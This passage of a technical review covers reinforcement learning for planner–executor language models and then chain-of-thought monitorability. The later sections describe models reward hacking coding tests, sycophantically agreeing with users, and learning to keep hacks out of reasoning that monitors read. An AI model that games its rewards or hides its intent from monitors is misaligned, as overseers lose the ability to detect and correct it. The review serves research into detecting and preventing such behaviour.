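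Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer conflicts between the rewards. Early in training, for example, a good plan may receive little reward because the model can't yet follow it. But the staged runs also ended with an epoch that rewarded only format and task completion, which is close to what the tests measured. The all-at-once runs rewarded plan ratings and obedience until the end. A run that used all the rewards for three epochs and then dropped the extra ones would show how much the last epoch contributes.

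In the same experiments, a separate planner and executor averaged 65.7, which was 3.9 points less than the single model. The separate models were each trained alone for two epochs, with no joint stage, so the gap could come from the missing joint stage rather than from using two models.

When joint training began for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rating of its plans dipped and then recovered. Lu and colleagues suspect the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. The rating may also have dipped simply because it had just stopped counting towards the reward.

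### Freezing one partner at a time

In *Memory Intelligence Agent*, Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions by searching for information. Qwen3-8B (the planner) wrote the search plans, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the executor) carried them out. The researchers first froze the planner and used GRPO to train the executor to follow plans and use its tools. They then froze the executor and trained the planner, also with GRPO.

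Qiao and colleagues call this alternating training, but they train each model only once, first the executor and then the planner. Once trained, the executor doesn't change, so the planner learns with the executor it will work with. The weakness is that the executor learned from an untrained planner's plans and never adapts to better ones.

The planner's reward rose more slowly and less steadily than the executor's. A plan affects the result only through what the executor does with it, so the planner gets a noisier signal. The planner receives 0.7 for a correct final answer and another 0.2 if the answer was correct before any revision of the plan. The remaining 0.1 depends on format and on revising the plan only when the first answer is wrong.

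The trained 8-billion-parameter planner beat an untrained 32-billion-parameter planner by an average of 2.4 points on seven benchmarks with images and 1.7 points on four text-only benchmarks, so training the planner evidently helped. But Qiao and colleagues didn't test training both models together, so the result doesn't establish that freezing one of them is better than training both together.

### When rollouts grow alike

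Joint training can also fail without a mismatch, because rollouts for the same question stop differing in reward. A model that solves every question half the time and a model that always solves half the questions and never the rest both score 50%, but only the first gives GRPO different rewards within a group to learn from. A model can drift from the first state to the second while its average score stays the same.

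*RAGEN* (2025) named one form of this failure the "echo trap". It trained models on simple multi-turn tasks, such as choosing between options with uncertain rewards (Bandit) or pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban). The models improved at first and then often collapsed. In Bandit, early rollouts contained varied reasoning about what the options' names might mean and what rewards the options might give, but later rollouts repeated the same reasoning almost word for word.

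The team says this happens because training amplifies whichever reasoning template earns a reward early on. That template then appears in more of the rollouts, leaving fewer alternatives to compare it with. Replacing GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic instead of comparing rollouts within a group, could delay the collapse but didn't stop the reasoning from deteriorating. The paper's remedy, StarPO-S, combines a critic, changes to the clipping, and a filter that favours tasks whose rollouts earn different rewards.

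The Qwen Team had a related problem in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, where the model predicts what a software environment will return. A recorded session with ten turns can supply ten training examples, each made up of one turn and everything before it. Training quickly collapsed when the team used all of them, and using only one turn from each session prevented this.

The team links this to the echo trap, although here the prompts were similar as well as the rollouts. Similar prompts probably make the updates less reliable, because a few sessions dominate the batch. The sessions averaged about 13 turns. If the gradients from 13 examples have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent examples.

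### A partner that stops contributing

Two roles can also collapse into one. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an earlier method in which a scaffold writer and a solver take turns on a mathematics problem. The writer plans and monitors progress, and the solver does the calculations. Both roles use the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets credit for the final answer.

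During training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The team measured influence by blocking attention to one turn and checking how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. The solver often returned a blank or summarised what the writer had said, while the writer did nearly all the reasoning. This "lazy agent" behaviour has much the same result as leakage. RLAD's single-model attempt failed in the opposite way, with the model losing its ability to write scaffolds.

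Zhang and colleagues blame the way ReMA's training objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two successful rollouts begin with the same plan, and one takes two turns while the other takes four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short rollout and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the reply that led to the quick finish twice as strongly. Early in training, rollouts with a lazy solver did have fewer turns.

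The argument works only for successes. In a short failure, the division doubles the penalty on each turn, contrary to the team's claim that a short failure gets a smaller penalty than a long one. The objective therefore favours short successes and long failures, much like the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. Whether it encourages laziness depends on how often lazy rollouts succeed.

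The team's own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division. It also rewards turns that influence the next turn, measuring influence as an average over similar turns in other rollouts. (As printed, the formula gives influential turns a lower score, which is presumably a mistake.) Finally, it lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

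| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, before training | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two roles, ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One role, GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two roles, Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA, which trains two roles, did worse than ordinary GRPO with one role, but Dr. MAMR did better. Restoring the division by the number of turns in the 7-billion-parameter version of Dr. MAMR lowered its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%.

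After 150 steps, ReMA's training reward fell to zero, while Dr. MAMR's stayed stable. Laziness alone doesn't explain the fall, because even if the solver contributes nothing, the writer should still be able to solve problems about as well as a single model. Something else must have failed, perhaps because of the same flawed objective. The two roles shared all their weights, so sharing weights doesn't keep both roles active, whatever protection against reward hacking the parameter-sharing theorem provides.

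### Rewarding variety

If the rollouts are too similar, a trainer can reward differences between them. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a very simple scaffold. At each step, a planner picks one of nine actions, such as analysing the problem, recalling a fact or checking the work. A frozen solver then receives a fixed instruction for that action.

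The team first looked at how earlier planners behaved on GSM8K. Two of them used only two action sequences each, and the more common one covered more than 75% of the problems. These planners had learned from examples or retrieved stored plans, so a lack of variety can arise without reinforcement learning.

In the new method, PG-HAP, rollout $i$ earns

$$R_i=\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]+\lambda\left(1-\frac{c_i-1}{N-1}\right)$$

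where $N$ is the number of rollouts for the question, $c_i$ is how many of them used the same sequence of actions as rollout $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If five of eight rollouts use one sequence and the other three each use their own, the five get $0.43\lambda$ and the three get the full $\lambda$.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, accuracy on GSM8K was 92.04% with the bonus and 89.46% without it, a difference of 34 problems. The best single sequence, applied to every problem, scored 89.16%, so the planner without the bonus was barely better than a fixed template, as one would expect if it had settled on a few sequences. The planner without the bonus was also worse than no planner, since the solver reached 91.28% when just shown a few worked examples. With the bonus, the planner's most common sequence covered 59% of the problems.

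A bonus for variety is also risky because it rewards an unusual sequence even when the answer is wrong, and when all eight answers are right, it alone determines the update. PG-HAP subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small $\lambda$ keeps the bonus's effect small. GRPO's division would remove this limit, as it does for the similarity score in *PLAN-TUNING*.

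Sequences drawn from nine possible actions are also easier to compare than written plans, which can differ in every sentence and still propose the same method. A bonus for different wording could therefore teach a model to paraphrase.

### Signs to watch during training

A training run can be collapsing even as its score rises. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a software-engineering run in which the validation score rose from 29.71 to 33.28 while the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76 and the number of degenerate attempts rose from 23 to 194. The team rejected that run and kept another. Their filter counts an attempt as degenerate if it stops within three turns without editing anything, fails without an edit, or fails after more than 60 turns. Part of the increase comes from the last rule, because most failures will count as degenerate once the average attempt takes 76 turns.

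Output length is easy to record and can change suddenly. In the TikZ experiment, the collapse under absolute correction credit began with corrections becoming more than five times as long in one iteration. Length can also grow because a model has learned to work through harder problems, so it helps to plot the lengths of successes and failures separately and to record how many rollouts reach the length limit.

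Entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, often falls as rollouts become repetitive, but it also falls when a model learns what to do. *ECHO* (2026) trained agents to ask questions that narrow down a set of candidates. Entropy fell during training, yet the questions stayed almost as varied as the measure allowed, and the agents solved 66.1% of their tasks, compared with 17.1% for agents trained with GRPO. Falling entropy is more worrying when the outputs for different tasks also become alike. A sharp rise in entropy can also be a bad sign, because penalising failed text shifts probability to other tokens, and with few successes to guide it, that probability can spread to nonsense.

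The spread of rewards within each group shows more directly how much GRPO can still learn. A trainer can log the share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, counting groups where all rollouts succeed separately from those where all fail. More all-success groups may mean that the questions have become too easy. More all-failure groups, or a falling spread while accuracy stays flat, suggest a loss of variety. In *RAGEN*, spikes in the gradient norm also accompanied the collapse.

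None of these measurements shows which model is failing. To find out, a trainer has to save versions of both models and test them in different combinations, as *JoMoHa* did. If a new solver does worse than an old one when neither has a scaffold, the solver itself has declined. If the new solver does equally well alone but worse with an old scaffold, it has become incompatible with that scaffold. The same test works when one model plays both roles, because an early version can write the plan and a later one can carry it out. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test can catch a large decline like the one on ALFWorld but could easily miss the start of one.

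## How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Besides swapping models and scaffolds, researchers can find out what has gone wrong in a training run by reading the model's reasoning. A model may write in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat on a test, which can be hard to tell from the finished program. Safety researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that a human or machine reader can detect such things from what it writes and does.

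*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that make reasoning useful to such a reader. *Legibility* means a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* means it contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. On the earlier counting question, a chain that jumps straight from the question to 47 is legible but has almost no coverage. Reasoning can have both properties and still not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. Checking whether it is requires the intervention tests described earlier.

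Training can make reasoning less informative by penalising its content, or by penalising the output, since the same weights produce both. It can also make a model capable enough to need little written reasoning.

### Penalising the reasoning

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second language model monitored the reasoning of models in training and detected them subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI then changed the reward to penalise misbehaviour the monitor flagged. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but the penalty didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent.

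Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for a coding task. Passing the tests earns 1, and a monitor subtracts 1 if the reasoning mentions cheating.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, fails the tests | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt, fails the tests | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1.73 |

Without the monitor, both cheating rollouts would get +1. With it, only the rollout that cheats without admitting it is reinforced, and the honest failures score no higher than the rollout that admits cheating. If a few rollouts leave out the admission, training makes the omission more common, even if the model has no intent to conceal anything.

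Google ran into the same problem by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

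If the solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, there were about 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell from 888 to about 801. That drop of a tenth is far smaller than the 61% drop in telltale vocabulary, so the model probably also used fewer telltale words for hacks that it still mentioned. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a big improvement while hacking was getting worse.

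In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs.

A grader that can read the reasoning can also put pressure on it, even with no explicit rule about it. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past runs and found that it had made the mistake too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader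 had scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Graders with access to the reasoning gave nearly the same scores as graders without it, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood mostly agrees, and estimates that its extra concern about deploying the models is 80% lower than it would have been without this evidence.

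Redwood is also concerned about rare statements. Suppose the reasoning mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. The comparison of graders could miss this too. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide an extra 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood's rough guess is that a run has ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% is still 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at around 3%. OpenAI ran several experiments, all but one of which put more samples under pressure than the training of any affected model had. The properties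 it measured didn't change much, but rare admissions might change at a different rate under pressure.

Training can put pressure on the reasoning even without a grader. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told open models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. A model trained with a KL penalty hacked with reasoning that didn't match its output, while one trained without the penalty hacked with reasoning that did. This may be because the penalty covers every token of the reasoning. A reference model that has been asked not to cheat would rarely write that it is about to, so the penalty discourages the policy from writing it. Two runs are too few to establish this, but it is worth investigating. It also complicates the case for using a KL penalty to keep a scaffold's wording natural, because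 natural wording can be misleading.

### When a penalty on the output spreads

Training may change what the reasoning reveals even if graders see and score only the output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the same weights write both the reasoning and the output, so rewarding outputs that look good to a grader may make the reasoning look good as well. For example, a model that has learned never to admit a shortcut in its answer may also have learned not to admit one in its reasoning.

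GRPO adds a more direct link, because the reasoning gets the same advantage as the output. Suppose a model is cheating on coding tests. Passing earns 1, and a grader that sees the program but not the reasoning subtracts 1 if it spots the cheat. The grader spots it 80% of the time when the reasoning describes the cheat openly, perhaps because a comment in the program mentions it, and 30% of the time when the reasoning is vague. Open reasoning then earns 0.2 on average and vague reasoning 0.7. If the model writes each kind half the time, open reasoning gets an average advantage of −0.25 and vague reasoning gets +0.25, before any division by the standard deviation.

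Vague reasoning leads to a higher reward here, so this isn't a credit assignment error. A perfect critic would push the model in the same direction, with less noise.

A trainer could instead withhold the output penalty from the reasoning tokens, using section-by-section advantages like SCOUT's. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, for passing the tests. However, the reasoning would no longer be trained to avoid plans that lead to penalised outputs. If the penalty is for dangerous advice, for instance, the model learns not to write the advice but is not directly trained against planning to write it. The reasoning and the output would also still share weights. Using separate models for the two would avoid this problem, provided the output penalty never reached the reasoning model, but the trainer would then have to keep the models compatible.

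The mechanism is clearer than how much it matters in practice. Redwood notes that reinforcement learning on outputs has been seen to affect the reasoning, and thinks this could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI. It has the same worry about supervised training on earlier models' outputs, which can pass uninformative reasoning on to later models. It therefore advises against focusing too heavily on banning rewards for reasoning, since even a perfect ban might not keep the reasoning informative.

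Developers can also select for unmentioned hacks across training runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that they may read the reasoning, find a hack, fix the environment and train again. Each fix is sensible, but the hacks that survive are the ones the model didn't mention in its reasoning, even if no run penalised it for mentioning them.

### Needing less written reasoning

A model can also write out less of its reasoning because it has less need to. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and *controllability*, or how well it can shape its chain of thought when asked to.

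They found that performance without a chain of thought improves as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about real text. For a text of $N$ tokens, to which the model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so this loss of information in the reasoning is a side effect of making models better, and careful reward design can't prevent it. Some architecture changes also make the reasoning less informative. A *looped transformer*, for example, passes each token through the same layers several times, which gives the model more computation without more visible text.

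In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that also shows a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without writing out their reasoning. draganover calls on all the leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

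A model that can answer without written reasoning may still explain itself, and an honest explanation remains useful. But a model that misbehaves on a task has to write down at least some of the work only if the task is too hard to do without written reasoning. Whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut that needs no working out depends on the model's habits, which training can change.

Controllability also matters, because a model that can't control its own reasoning would struggle to keep anything out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that control was low across leading reasoning models. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control. At least one model was already an exception. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has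 more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models didn't appear to reduce monitorability much, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the later study, which measured two stand-ins for monitorability that its own summary describes as imperfect. Still, Wang and colleagues think the two measures together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several properties that make AI systems monitorable as weakening.

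The December 2025 work suggests one way to recover some monitorability. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it requires more computation each time it is used.

### Should the reasoning earn a reward?

Many methods described earlier reward a plan or a chain of thought for its quality, and some of them work. If these rewards also make the reasoning less informative, a developer has to decide whether the gain is worth it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* leaves that question open. Supervising the reasoning might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions, but might also make the model reason more safely and help with tasks whose outputs are hard to evaluate.

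OpenAI's policy is not to grade the reasoning of its reasoning models during reinforcement learning. This gives up a training signal, most obviously when every rollout in a group fails and only a plan reward could distinguish a good attempt from a hopeless one. That loss seems unjustified for a model of a few billion parameters learning to plan mathematics problems, since little in its plans needs monitoring. For an agent with access to real systems, the reasoning may be the best available evidence of what it is doing, and that evidence matters more than a point or two of accuracy.

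Whether a model learns to hide things also depends on what training rewards or penalizes. SCOUT's reward for accurate bounding boxes doesn't encourage hiding anything, but a penalty for mentioning a hack does, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to leave out the mention. Most quality scores fall somewhere between the two. A judge that gives ugly reasoning low scores, for example, can discourage a model from admitting to a hack even if nobody intended that.

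Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding the reasoning for being informative. Their added training stage, which needs neither labels nor a monitor, rewards the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the output. For a task $x$, reasoning $c$ and output $y$, the standard definition is

$$I(c;y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

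Here $p(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability of the output given the reasoning $c$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is its probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written. Suppose a model cheats on a task half the time. The mutual information about that choice is $\log 2$, or 0.69, if the reasoning always makes clear whether the model is about to cheat, and zero if the reasoning looks the same either way. Reasoning that doesn't reveal a hack therefore earns less reward, the opposite of what happened in Google's run.

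They tried this on three models whose reasoning might be hard to monitor because of training that compressed it, training against a monitor, or supervised training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. Monitors also got better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

The definition has a gap, because mutual information rewards a signal whether or not people can understand it. A model that began with "So" before cheating and "First" otherwise would also score 0.69, even though a human reader would learn nothing from those words. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the models didn't develop such a code in these experiments, but longer training could be a harder test.

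### Moving the strategy into a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead improve the instructions and leave the weights of the task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, unchanged. A stronger model writes the system prompt, the instructions that the task model reads before every task. In this report's terms, the stronger model is a scaffold writer and the prompt is one scaffold for all tasks. Because the weights stay fixed, whatever the reward teaches has to end up in readable text.

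They used an existing method called GEPA, which works as follows.

1. GEPA keeps a pool of system prompts, starting with one.
2. It picks a prompt and has the solver attempt a small batch of tasks with it.
3. The stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, and revises the prompt.
4. If the revision earns more on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation reward.

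In step 2, GEPA chooses among prompts that score best on at least one validation task. A prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it does best on one task, which keeps the search from focusing only on one early success.

The experiments used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Task | The flaw | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, multiple-choice questions | Half the questions include a hint to a wrong answer, and only that answer earns the reward | Giving the hinted answer |
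| Targeted Sycophancy, replies to users with delusional ideas | Users who trust AI reward agreement | Agreeing with those users but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain, linking words through common phrases | The grader reads the model's comments on its own answer | Leaving out honest criticism |

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same solver with reinforcement learning. For responses that hacked, they measured how often the hack was mentioned in the system prompt (for GEPA) or the chain of thought (for reinforcement learning). Among models that hacked often, the system prompts mentioned the hack more consistently on all three tasks. These prompts usually described the strategy in detail, while most chains of thought that mentioned it did so in passing. A language model judged these cases and agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, compared with 93% agreement among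 the annotators.

Part of this advantage is built into the comparison. A prompt applies to every task, so one sentence describing a hack counts for every hack that follows, whereas a chain of thought has to mention the hack each time. Still, reading one prompt instead of thousands of chains of thought is a real benefit for someone looking for problems. In most of the GEPA runs, the stronger model's instructions also included a request to look for hacking strategies, because it otherwise tended not to suggest them, so the resulting prompts would naturally describe hacks. An additional analysis without this request, which is a fairer test, suggests that prompts are still easier to monitor.

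People can also edit a strategy if they can read it. A language model that was told which hack to look for removed only the offending instructions from the optimised prompts. This lowered the flawed reward, made hacking less common, and improved performance by the intended standard. There is no equally simple way to delete a strategy from a model's weights. The same team also had a language model cut instructions that didn't affect the reward, which often shortened the prompts substantially.

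A prompt can hold only so much information, though, and on two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many solver attempts as GEPA. All three hacks are simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and chains of thought are least reliable for such hacks. For complicated exploits in code, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as chains of thought, and not necessarily more so. In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking indirectly, without describing it.

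The two kinds of training can be combined. When the stronger model was also given responses from a solver trained with reinforcement learning, it could turn some of what that solver had learned into written instructions. Adding the trained solver's reasoning to these responses never significantly raised the reward. A developer could also optimise a prompt first, read it for exploits, and repair the reward before reinforcement learning begins. This wouldn't catch hacks that the prompt search misses, but the repairs wouldn't favour hacks that the model's reasoning doesn't mention.
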